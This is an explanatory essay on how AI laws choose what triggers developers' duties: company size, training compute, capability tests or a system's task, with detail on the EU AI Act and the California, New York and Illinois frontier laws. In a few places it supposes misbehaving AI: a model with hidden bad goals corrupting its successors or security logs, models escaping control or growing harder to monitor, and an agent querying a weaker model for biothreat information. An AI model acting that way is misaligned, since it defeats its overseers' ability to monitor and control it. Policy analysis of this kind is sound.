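# Defining AI developers' obligations by what systems do rather than who builds them

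## What sets off a legal duty, and why the choice matters for AI

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose duties on companies and public bodies, such as testing a model before releasing it, reporting accidents, or giving reasons for a refusal. Every such law must also set a trigger for each duty, meaning the fact that brings the duty into force. The trigger may be a fact about the company, such as its revenue, a fact about the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it, or the task a system performs, such as ranking job applicants or steering a car. Legislators face this choice often. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

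### Trigger and substance

The trigger of a duty, meaning the condition that makes it apply, is separate from its substance, meaning what the law then requires. A speed limit binds everyone who drives. A capital rule, which makes a lender fund part of its business with shareholders' money so that shareholders bear losses first, binds only banks. A legislature could instead write a speed limit that binds only large haulage firms, or a capital rule that binds anyone who makes loans.

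In AI law, too, the trigger for a duty need not match what the duty covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a possible statute that would cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of a computation). The duties could then include matters that have little to do with that model, such as the firm's internal governance or its defences against sabotage by its own staff.

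Many triggers are numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. For example, US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve pays closer attention to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Thresholds are crude because risk mostly rises gradually while the rule takes effect at a single point, and because the quantity officials can measure is only a proxy for the danger they care about.

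The two choices are partly linked, because some triggers come too late for some duties. A developer can estimate training compute (the total number of operations used in training) before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and nobody knows how many people will rely on it until after release. A duty about choosing training data therefore cannot sensibly depend on the number of users, since training is over by the time the developer learns that the duty applies. It also matters who checks whether a duty applies. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that many companies may do nothing if they alone decide whether a law covers them.

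The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the scope of that duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 that involved RubyGems, a public library of software, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

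### Company, model or task

An entity-based trigger depends on a fact about the organisation, such as its revenue, headcount or annual spending on AI research. A model-based trigger depends on a property of the model, usually training compute or a capability measured by tests. A function-based trigger depends on the task a system performs, whoever built it. Writers on AI policy mostly call this "use-based". Financial regulators call it "activity-based", the term in the Bank for International Settlements' framework for choosing between rules for firms and rules for activities.

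Lawmakers who choose a use-based trigger must still decide who carries the duty, although the term "use-based" can misleadingly suggest that it must be the user. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have applied to AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on someone's access to services such as banking or to opportunities such as employment. Although the bill's trigger was the system's task, Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it placed duties on developers and distributors as well as on the businesses using the systems.

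Real statutes also mix triggers, such as the model's properties and the developer's size. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable general-purpose models, covers those trained with more than 10^26 operations but reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds slightly differently, into properties of the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself and its impact. Their impact category is only partly about the task, because it includes the type of use, such as hiring or criminal justice, but also the number of users, which indicates little about the task.

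The clearest American example of a function-based trigger applies to the federal government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, set minimum practices in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB replaced that memorandum in April 2025. Both versions list uses that agencies must presume to be covered, including emergency services, the medical functions of medical devices and risk assessments in law enforcement. Under both, no system is too simple to count as AI.

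That last provision matters for systems like one described in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025), a score that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to assess its patients' health risks. The score comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that runs on an ordinary laptop. It falls far below any compute threshold now in force, but a bad score could affect a patient's care. Conversely, an agency might draft newsletters with a model that cost a billion dollars to train, and the memoranda's minimum practices would hardly apply to it.

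### Who does what in the supply chain

A law that bases duties on the task being done must still assign those duties to someone, and there is usually more than one candidate. Distinguishing the model from the system helps. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its architecture and its parameters, the numbers set by training, and that a system is the model plus everything else needed to use it, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

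Many parties can contribute to hiring software before an employer uses it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes one chain in which a tool that reads scanned documents feeds a tool that extracts their text. The text goes into a prediction of each candidate's quality, and the prediction goes into the finished hiring product.

The roles in such a chain are easier to follow with the applicant in mind:

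- The developer trains the underlying model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all do this.
- A downstream developer adapts somebody else's model, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, include individuals in this group as well as companies.
- The vendor sells the finished system and may never have trained a model.
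- The deployer puts the system to work on a particular task. Here that is the employer.
- The affected person is the applicant, who had no part in building or choosing any of it.

One company can fill several of these roles. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a longer chain of seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and place Google in four of them because it rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and runs applications. They recommend regulating each role "regardless of who performs each function". This resembles a function-based trigger, but by "function" they mean a position in the supply chain, such as training models or running applications. A function-based trigger depends on what the system does in the world, such as rejecting an applicant, and could lead to duties at any point in the chain.

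*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that customises a model, and "user" for the organisation at the end. The EU AI Act calls that end organisation the deployer. The Act's sense suits a discussion of tasks better because it refers to whoever decided to give the system the task.

Knowledge is also spread along the chain. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know the limits and known failures of their models but not how customers will use them. The firms that customise a model for a sector are often smaller and less technically able than its developer. The organisation that finally uses the system understands its own use best but may not know about weaknesses found earlier in the chain. Placing the whole burden on any one of them makes it responsible for things it can neither see nor control. *Regulating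 AI Agents* (2026) calls this the many-hands problem. It becomes harder with AI agents, software that takes actions over many steps with little human direction, because an agent can choose its own methods and use other AI systems.

Courts have begun to consider which layer of an AI system to blame. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because parts of the application had elicited the material. The ruling looks right on those facts, but it depended on being able to trace the behaviour to one layer.

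### Governmental roles and safety-critical roles

Two kinds of task raise the question of function most sharply. The first is governmental, such as deciding who receives a public benefit, whom the police should watch, or who may leave jail before trial. The US Constitution limits how officials make these decisions. When a private company's system makes them, the worry is that it exercises the same power without those limits. American courts partly address this with the public function test, which treats a private body as the state if it performs a task that was traditionally and exclusively the government's.

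The other sort is safety-critical. A failure can injure people or disable something that many others depend on, as with the control software of a power grid, a medical device or a self-driving car. The danger is much the same whether a ministry or a private company runs the system.

These two worries call for different duties, and a doctrine that courts built for one may not address the other at all. When a system denies someone a benefit, that person needs a fair procedure, reasons for the decision and protection from discrimination. Someone who lives below a dam needs an operator who takes care, tests the control software and reports near misses. If a court held that the dam's private operator counted as the state, the neighbours might gain constitutional claims against it, but the ruling would not get the floodgates tested. A benefits system could likewise pass every reliability test and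 still turn people away without explanation.

In practice the distinction is less clear. OMB's 2024 memorandum separated "safety-impacting" AI, which significantly affects things such as human life or critical infrastructure, from "rights-impacting" AI, which significantly affects things such as civil liberties or access to services. For both, agencies had to complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and data quality. They also had to test how the system performed in real conditions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. Only rights-impacting AI required extra practices on equity, fairness and discrimination, as the National Law Review noted.

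OMB's 2025 replacement, issued under a new administration, merged the two categories into "high-impact AI". Friedler and Selbst find that largely the same systems trigger the duties, and that the rule requiring agencies to stop using a system that fails the minimum practices is also largely unchanged. Part of the substance did change, with bias and equity given less priority.

The memoranda apply to private companies only indirectly, when an agency buys or commissions their systems. Also, not everything that affects rights is a governmental role. For example, an employer can seriously wrong the job applicants it screens without doing anything that was ever the state's job.

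AI-specific law elsewhere tends to pair each kind of duty with its own kind of trigger. Maldonado points out that the safety statutes on the most capable models target catastrophes such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Rules on discrimination and surveillance sit in other laws, such as Colorado's on automated decisions, and depend on how people use a system. Maldonado would keep these two kinds of law separate. This can leave a gap, because a modest model that runs a water plant may fall below the compute threshold of the safety statutes and outside the scope of the laws on discrimination and surveillance. Older laws on particular industries may cover it, and some newer ones tie safety duties to the task. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, includes what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for the vehicles themselves.

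### The question and the main camps

When a private company or an AI agent takes on the state's work, or work on which other people's safety depends, the law can attach duties to the task, the model or the company. Most of the arguments about which to choose come from an existing debate, but much of that debate concerns the most powerful general-purpose models, so its camps do not correspond exactly to these three options.

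Supporters of use-based regulation want the law to regulate what people do with AI. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, compares a model to a hammer: the law punishes a person who hurts somebody with a hammer but has no special rules for how manufacturers make hammers.

Supporters of model-based regulation would put the burden of compliance on developers and leave users free to apply the technology as they see fit. The best-known American bill of this kind was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

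Supporters of entity-based regulation, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, would target the large companies that build the most advanced systems. They argue that much of the risk comes from a company's overall conduct, and that companies change more slowly than models.

Bommasani and colleagues would choose different triggers depending on the law's aim. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt firms by headcount or revenue, while one that fears misuse of a dangerous capability could use test results. For society-wide disruption, they suggest looking at how widely people use the system and what they use it for.

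## Duties that depend on the model's training compute or capabilities

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things such as public health, security or fundamental rights.

SB 1047 would have made developers of covered models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, critics objected that falling compute prices would push more and more ordinary models over the compute threshold. Legislators then limited coverage to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Later statutes, such as California's SB 53, combine compute with the developer's revenue. The EU's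 rules are in force and far more detailed, so they better illustrate how a compute threshold works.

### What developers count and what follows

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include two formulas that developers can use to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model. The hardware formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed actually achieved. The model formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. It is an approximation for the standard design of large language model, which takes roughly six operations per parameter to train on each token. A model with 100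 billion parameters would therefore cross 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Meeting both criteria suggests but does not settle that a model is general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech stays outside the rules because its range of tasks is too narrow.

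The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must estimate the model's training compute before the main training run starts. If it expects the total to pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used slightly more than 10^25.

Once a model crosses the threshold, its provider must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot base this argument on safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, on grounds such as its test results or its number of users.

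### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Compute also decides when a company that adapts somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose a hospital software firm fine-tunes a model that has 70 billion parameters and whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

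- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens of medical text: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The firm is below the threshold by a factor of 5,000. The number of parameters is the same before and after the modification, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens, and the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion to become the provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

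If the firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the line at a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. Oddly, the line for the 70-billion-parameter model would drop to about a sixtieth of its previous level just because the original developer had kept its figures secret.

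A modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

The rule is weak because it measures effort, and a small effort can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens might be enough to turn a general chatbot into a tool for deciding which patients a doctor sees first. One of six technical studies that the European Commission (2025) published proposes classifying modified models by how their behaviour changes instead. That would be closer to the Commission's stated aim of catching significant changes in generality, capability or risk.

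### Why legislators chose compute

In 2023 Toner and Fist ran a series of workshops on how to define "frontier AI" in law. They reported that training compute was fairly easy to define and measure, and that for a given type of model it correlated strongly with what the model could do. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold would exempt small developers automatically.

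Compute also let officials roughly predict how strong a model would be. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points to "scaling laws", the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as developers add data and compute. Using compute also let officials keep the burden on a few rich companies. Outsiders can sometimes check the figure, since data centre operators know how much computing their customers do.

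Toner and Fist still doubted that compute would be enough by itself. They expected strict rules to encourage creative accounting and compared the problem to banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 has led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

### Why compute became a weaker guide

OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, though people disagree about whether it would have covered o1.

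Reinforcement learning counts towards total training compute, but it can add a lot of capability for relatively little compute. Training after the initial stage once took about 1% of the compute budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that put this share at 10 to 20% by 2025.

A reasoning model also performs better when it uses more computation to answer. A training-compute threshold doesn't count that computation, because it happens while people use the model. A deployer with a large budget may get capabilities from a model that a user on a cheap plan would never see.

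A developer can also split a hard task among dozens or hundreds of small models running at once, each far below the threshold, and nobody adds up their compute. Caputo notes that the AI Act's wording makes this worse, because these provisions apply to "models" while systems and agents may become the larger source of risk.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are some months behind the leading closed ones. As training methods become more efficient, an ability that today needs more than 10^25 FLOP may soon be available in a free model trained with less. One way to reduce the compute needed is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model toward the smaller one's total. If regulators later decide that the smaller model is dangerous, they can order its provider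 to withdraw it, but they cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

Large training runs may still be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models to exceed whatever threshold legislators set now. They object that many less remarkable models will exceed it too and take up officials' time. In the EU, the providers of those models would have to notify the Commission and then argue for an exemption, unless the Commission uses its power to raise the threshold. Caputo suspects that officials will in practice rely on knowing which few companies matter. If so, a trigger formally based on models would work more like one based on companies.

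### What should go into the count

Ball and Ramakrishnan also list cases in which reasonable people would count differently. The European Commission's guidelines, published eleven days after their paper, settle some of these cases.

- **Synthetic data.** Developers use AI models to generate training material for other models. They must count the compute behind it, including for samples they threw away, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer could apparently shrink its total by publishing the data.
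- **Failed runs.** Training often crashes and restarts from a saved checkpoint. Providers must count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests that they can ignore the lost stretch. If an experimental technique altered the final model's parameters but brought no improvement, they probably have to include it, because all compute that directly updates the parameters counts.
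- **Continual learning.** A model that keeps learning while people use it has no clear end to its training. The Act's preamble refers to computation before deployment, yet the Commission treats a provider's later development as part of the same model and expects it to keep monitoring the total.
- **Architectures found by AI.** Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. The Commission excludes compute that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans". It has no stated answer for lessons learnt by an AI.

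*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, briefed an advisory forum on the automation of AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but they worry that each US state would answer them differently, so that a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another under identically worded laws. The EU avoids that problem because it has a single regulator, which dealt with most of the questions in a short annex. But the annex will need regular revision, and developers can see from each exclusion where to move their compute.

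### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues class training compute as a "cost", like money spent, and reserve their "model" category for properties such as test results. Compute is an attractive basis for duties because it is known earlier than most of the alternatives in their four categories.

| Threshold based on | Example | When it is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models and catches large firms that are only trying AI out |
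| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Poor guide to risk and soon out of date |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know |

They conclude that legislators should never use compute alone. It works best as a cheap first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Test results and impact fit the aims of safety law better but are harder to apply. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the EU, addresses impact by proposing a way to measure how widely a model has spread. Some risks, such as bias, become a concern for society mainly when many people rely on the same model.

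### Capability triggers and the incentive not to test

Of the model-based triggers, a capability trigger is the closest to a test of what a system can do. Capability is the AI Act's underlying test, and the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model meets it. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a standard that rises as the field advances.

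Duties that depend on a model's capabilities require a way to measure them. A study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores on several benchmarks, including GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, and HumanEval, a programming test. A statistical method would set the weight of each benchmark, and the regulator would choose a reference model to fix the threshold. The study recommends updating the approach every six months. Even that may be too slow, since leading models have now largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. The regulator would also have to specify how long a model may spend on each answer and which tools it may use, because both affect the score.

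Measuring a model's general ability is also different from measuring how dangerous it is. A legislature worried about cyberattacks would want a test of cyberattack skills, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that researchers do not yet agree on which dangerous properties matter or how to measure them. These properties may also appear in the middle of training, when they are hardest to assess.

Critics' most serious objection to capability-based duties is that if a worrying test result triggers them, a developer can avoid them by not running the test. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers' own research for much of what it knows about AI risks.

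One response is to make testing compulsory. Every developer above an easily measured initial threshold would have to run the tests, and heavier duties would depend only on the results. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend such tiers for the EU, with the most expensive safety evaluations only for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. The initial threshold would probably be based on compute, though, so capable models trained with less compute would still not have to be tested. Developers could also run the tests half-heartedly, which is a reason to let outsiders repeat them.

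The EU's second reply is to put the burden of proof on the provider. A provider above 10^25 FLOP that wants an exemption must produce evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. If it has not evaluated its model's capabilities, it has little evidence to offer and its duties continue. Not knowing those capabilities therefore helps a provider only below the threshold, where the Commission relies mainly on its power to evaluate and designate models itself. For the largest models, putting the burden of proof on the provider seems to meet most of the objection.

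Even a perfect capability test would measure what a model could do, regardless of how people use it. Duties based on such a test would therefore not cover the Department of Veterans Affairs' patient score, just as duties based on a compute threshold do not.

### The EU rules in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, have them withdrawn from the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the figures of 10^23, 10^25 and one third, which appear to be unchanged.

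The Commission has few people to check what providers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify compute figures and test results.

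The 2026 amendments to the Act delayed the rules for high-risk uses. Some will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The EU is therefore enforcing its duties on powerful models at least 16 months before its main duties on high-risk tasks take effect.

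## Duties that depend on the company's size or name

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that combines a compute threshold with a test of the developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base obligations mainly on the company itself. Their proposal covers only developers of the most advanced systems, and they counted five to ten such developers in the United States in 2025. It does not cover narrower software, such as tools that recognise faces or process insurance claims.

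### Dangers that belong to no single model

The case for regulating companies rests partly on dangers that rules about models would miss. A developer might discover a far more efficient way to train AI but guard the method badly. A foreign government could then steal it and build powerful models of its own, even if the developer's models had passed every test. Testing models also would not reveal that a company had failed to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems, or had quietly abolished an internal body meant to prevent such things.

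A model can do damage without reaching a customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to make money on financial markets. The risk depends partly on the model, but also on the trading strategy, the staff involved and the other software the model works with.

Some models may be dangerous only in combination. In another of their examples, a developer makes sure its strongest AI agent has no information about unpublished research that could help someone create a biological threat. The same company keeps a much weaker model that has some of that information. Each model might pass a safety test on its own, but the precaution does little good if the agent can query the weaker model. An inspector would have to look at the whole company to notice the risk.

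Faults can also spread from one system to another. If a developer uses a model with hidden bad goals to train its successors or to watch for intruders, the new models or the security logs become suspect.

These cases are hypothetical, but the in-house one is the least speculative because developers already use their models heavily in their own research. It is also the one a rule about released products would most obviously miss.

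### Why companies are easier to follow than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, so American law mostly regulates drugs product by product. A breakdown in a bank's internal processes can make a previously safe product risky overnight, which is why much of the law applies to the bank as a whole. With AI, attackers keep finding new ways to trick models after release, so somebody has to keep watching a system for as long as people use it.

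Companies also change more slowly than models do. The leading developers stayed largely the same when reasoning models arrived. Legislators without technical training can follow which companies spend the most on AI more easily than how models are trained.

A law that regulates companies can avoid defining what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a disclosure for each new model has to define how big a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in any of its systems. Between reports, the company would disclose decisions likely to greatly increase capability or add serious risk.

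That only partly solves the problem. Someone still has to judge which decisions are likely to bring a "substantial" gain, and a company that dislikes disclosure will judge in its own favor. But a company could not avoid disclosure by describing a new model as an update to an old one.

The last part of the argument is that few officials understand frontier AI, and that a high spending threshold would direct them to a few companies while sparing start-ups. This seems to be the strongest practical point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a proposal for testing models before release, warns that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that the government agency has the staff and tools to keep up. It also counts roughly five frontier labs, few enough that government staff might assess them faster than a new industry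 of private assessors could.

### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on certain AI research and development, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. The research must aim at models with broad abilities, including reasoning or adaptability "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". Legislators could choose another sum or count only spending on compute.

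The reference to plans is useful because the law would then apply to a new company with rich backers before it had finished its first large training run.

The wording still leaves models in the definition, because somebody must decide which projects aim at broad, human-like ability. A company such as Google would have to separate its spending on those projects from the cost of improving its search engine. The exact total would matter only for a company near the spending threshold, which would have a reason to call some of its researchers product engineers.

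They accept that a fixed sum also goes out of date, but expect legislators to revise it less often than a compute threshold. Legislators can also change the figure for political reasons. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025).

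### How California, New York and Illinois draw the line

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

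New York reached the same definition by amending its law. Its RAISE Act originally covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced much of its text in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

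Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same two tests. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models across the country.

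All three laws put some duties on every frontier developer. Developers must publish basic information about each new model when they release it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also report serious incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Large frontier developers have to do much more. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models in-house. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. By default, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of in-house use every three months.

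The main differences are in timing and enforcement. The New York column below follows the amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026), and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
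| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must file details of their owners | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

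The penalties in the last row apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report a serious incident, but none of the three laws lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty if it fails to. Revenue therefore matters more in practice than the definition of "frontier developer" suggests.

Revenue is also a different measure from research spending. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but has no sales would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion on qualifying research. The state laws would not count it as large, however powerful its models. Under those laws, a company whose sales take off in the spring becomes large only the following January, but an established company with plenty of revenue from other businesses would count as large as soon as it started training its first frontier model.

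### Which dangers and tasks the state laws reach

The state laws address some of the dangers that no model test would catch. They require frameworks to cover in-house use and internal governance. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so it could not quietly abolish a safeguard the framework describes.

California's whistleblower rules protect a frontier developer's employees with safety responsibilities when they warn of catastrophic risk from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including non-frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The rules could therefore cover a warning about the weaker model with knowledge of biological threats. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models only, so a warning about the weaker model alone might not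 qualify for protection there.

Theft gets less attention. The required security measures concern a model's parameters and do not mention secret training methods. Under all three laws, theft of a frontier model's parameters is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so the report would come too late to prevent that harm. A federal bill from July 2026 seems to do better, because its definition of a critical incident includes unauthorised access to a model's parameters and does not mention injury, according to the summary in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

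The task a model performs has little effect on these duties. The laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

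Suppose a frontier model operating a dam's floodgates makes an ordinary error and 60 people drown. The death toll is high enough for the laws' definition, but the accident still seems to fall outside it, because the model did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and probably did nothing that would be murder if a human did it. A model that wrongly refuses benefits to thousands of people is even further from meeting the definition.

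The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include only non-governmental bodies, so a public agency training its own frontier model would not be a frontier developer. These laws are therefore least useful when AI does the government's work. New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

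*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. That is a reasonable defence of what the laws require of frontier developers, but it does not help with AI used at a dam or in a benefits office, where the duties would have to fit the task.

### Whom the federal proposals cover

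*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had produced by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in what the regulator would control.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Of the three, it is closest to ordinary product regulation. A company could run risky experiments internally for months before it had to apply for a licence, unless other parts of the law prohibited this.

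The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI developers to test models before the company used them itself, as well as before release. The regulator could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to a company's research, and could require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A limit on the rate of growth could hardly apply to one finished model, since it concerns how fast a company moves from one model to the next, so this duty has to be triggered by the company. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in this field.

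Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The original version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Trahan as a cosponsor, based developers' duties on their size. One of its Republican backers described the target as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An online summary of that version by the legislation tracker PRIA lists thresholds of $50 million for developers in general and $5 billion in revenue for very large firms.

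An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, also counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had at least $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws have no such minimum, so a non-profit laboratory with almost no revenue would have to submit basic reports to California if it trained a large enough model, though the federal draft would not have treated it as a frontier developer.

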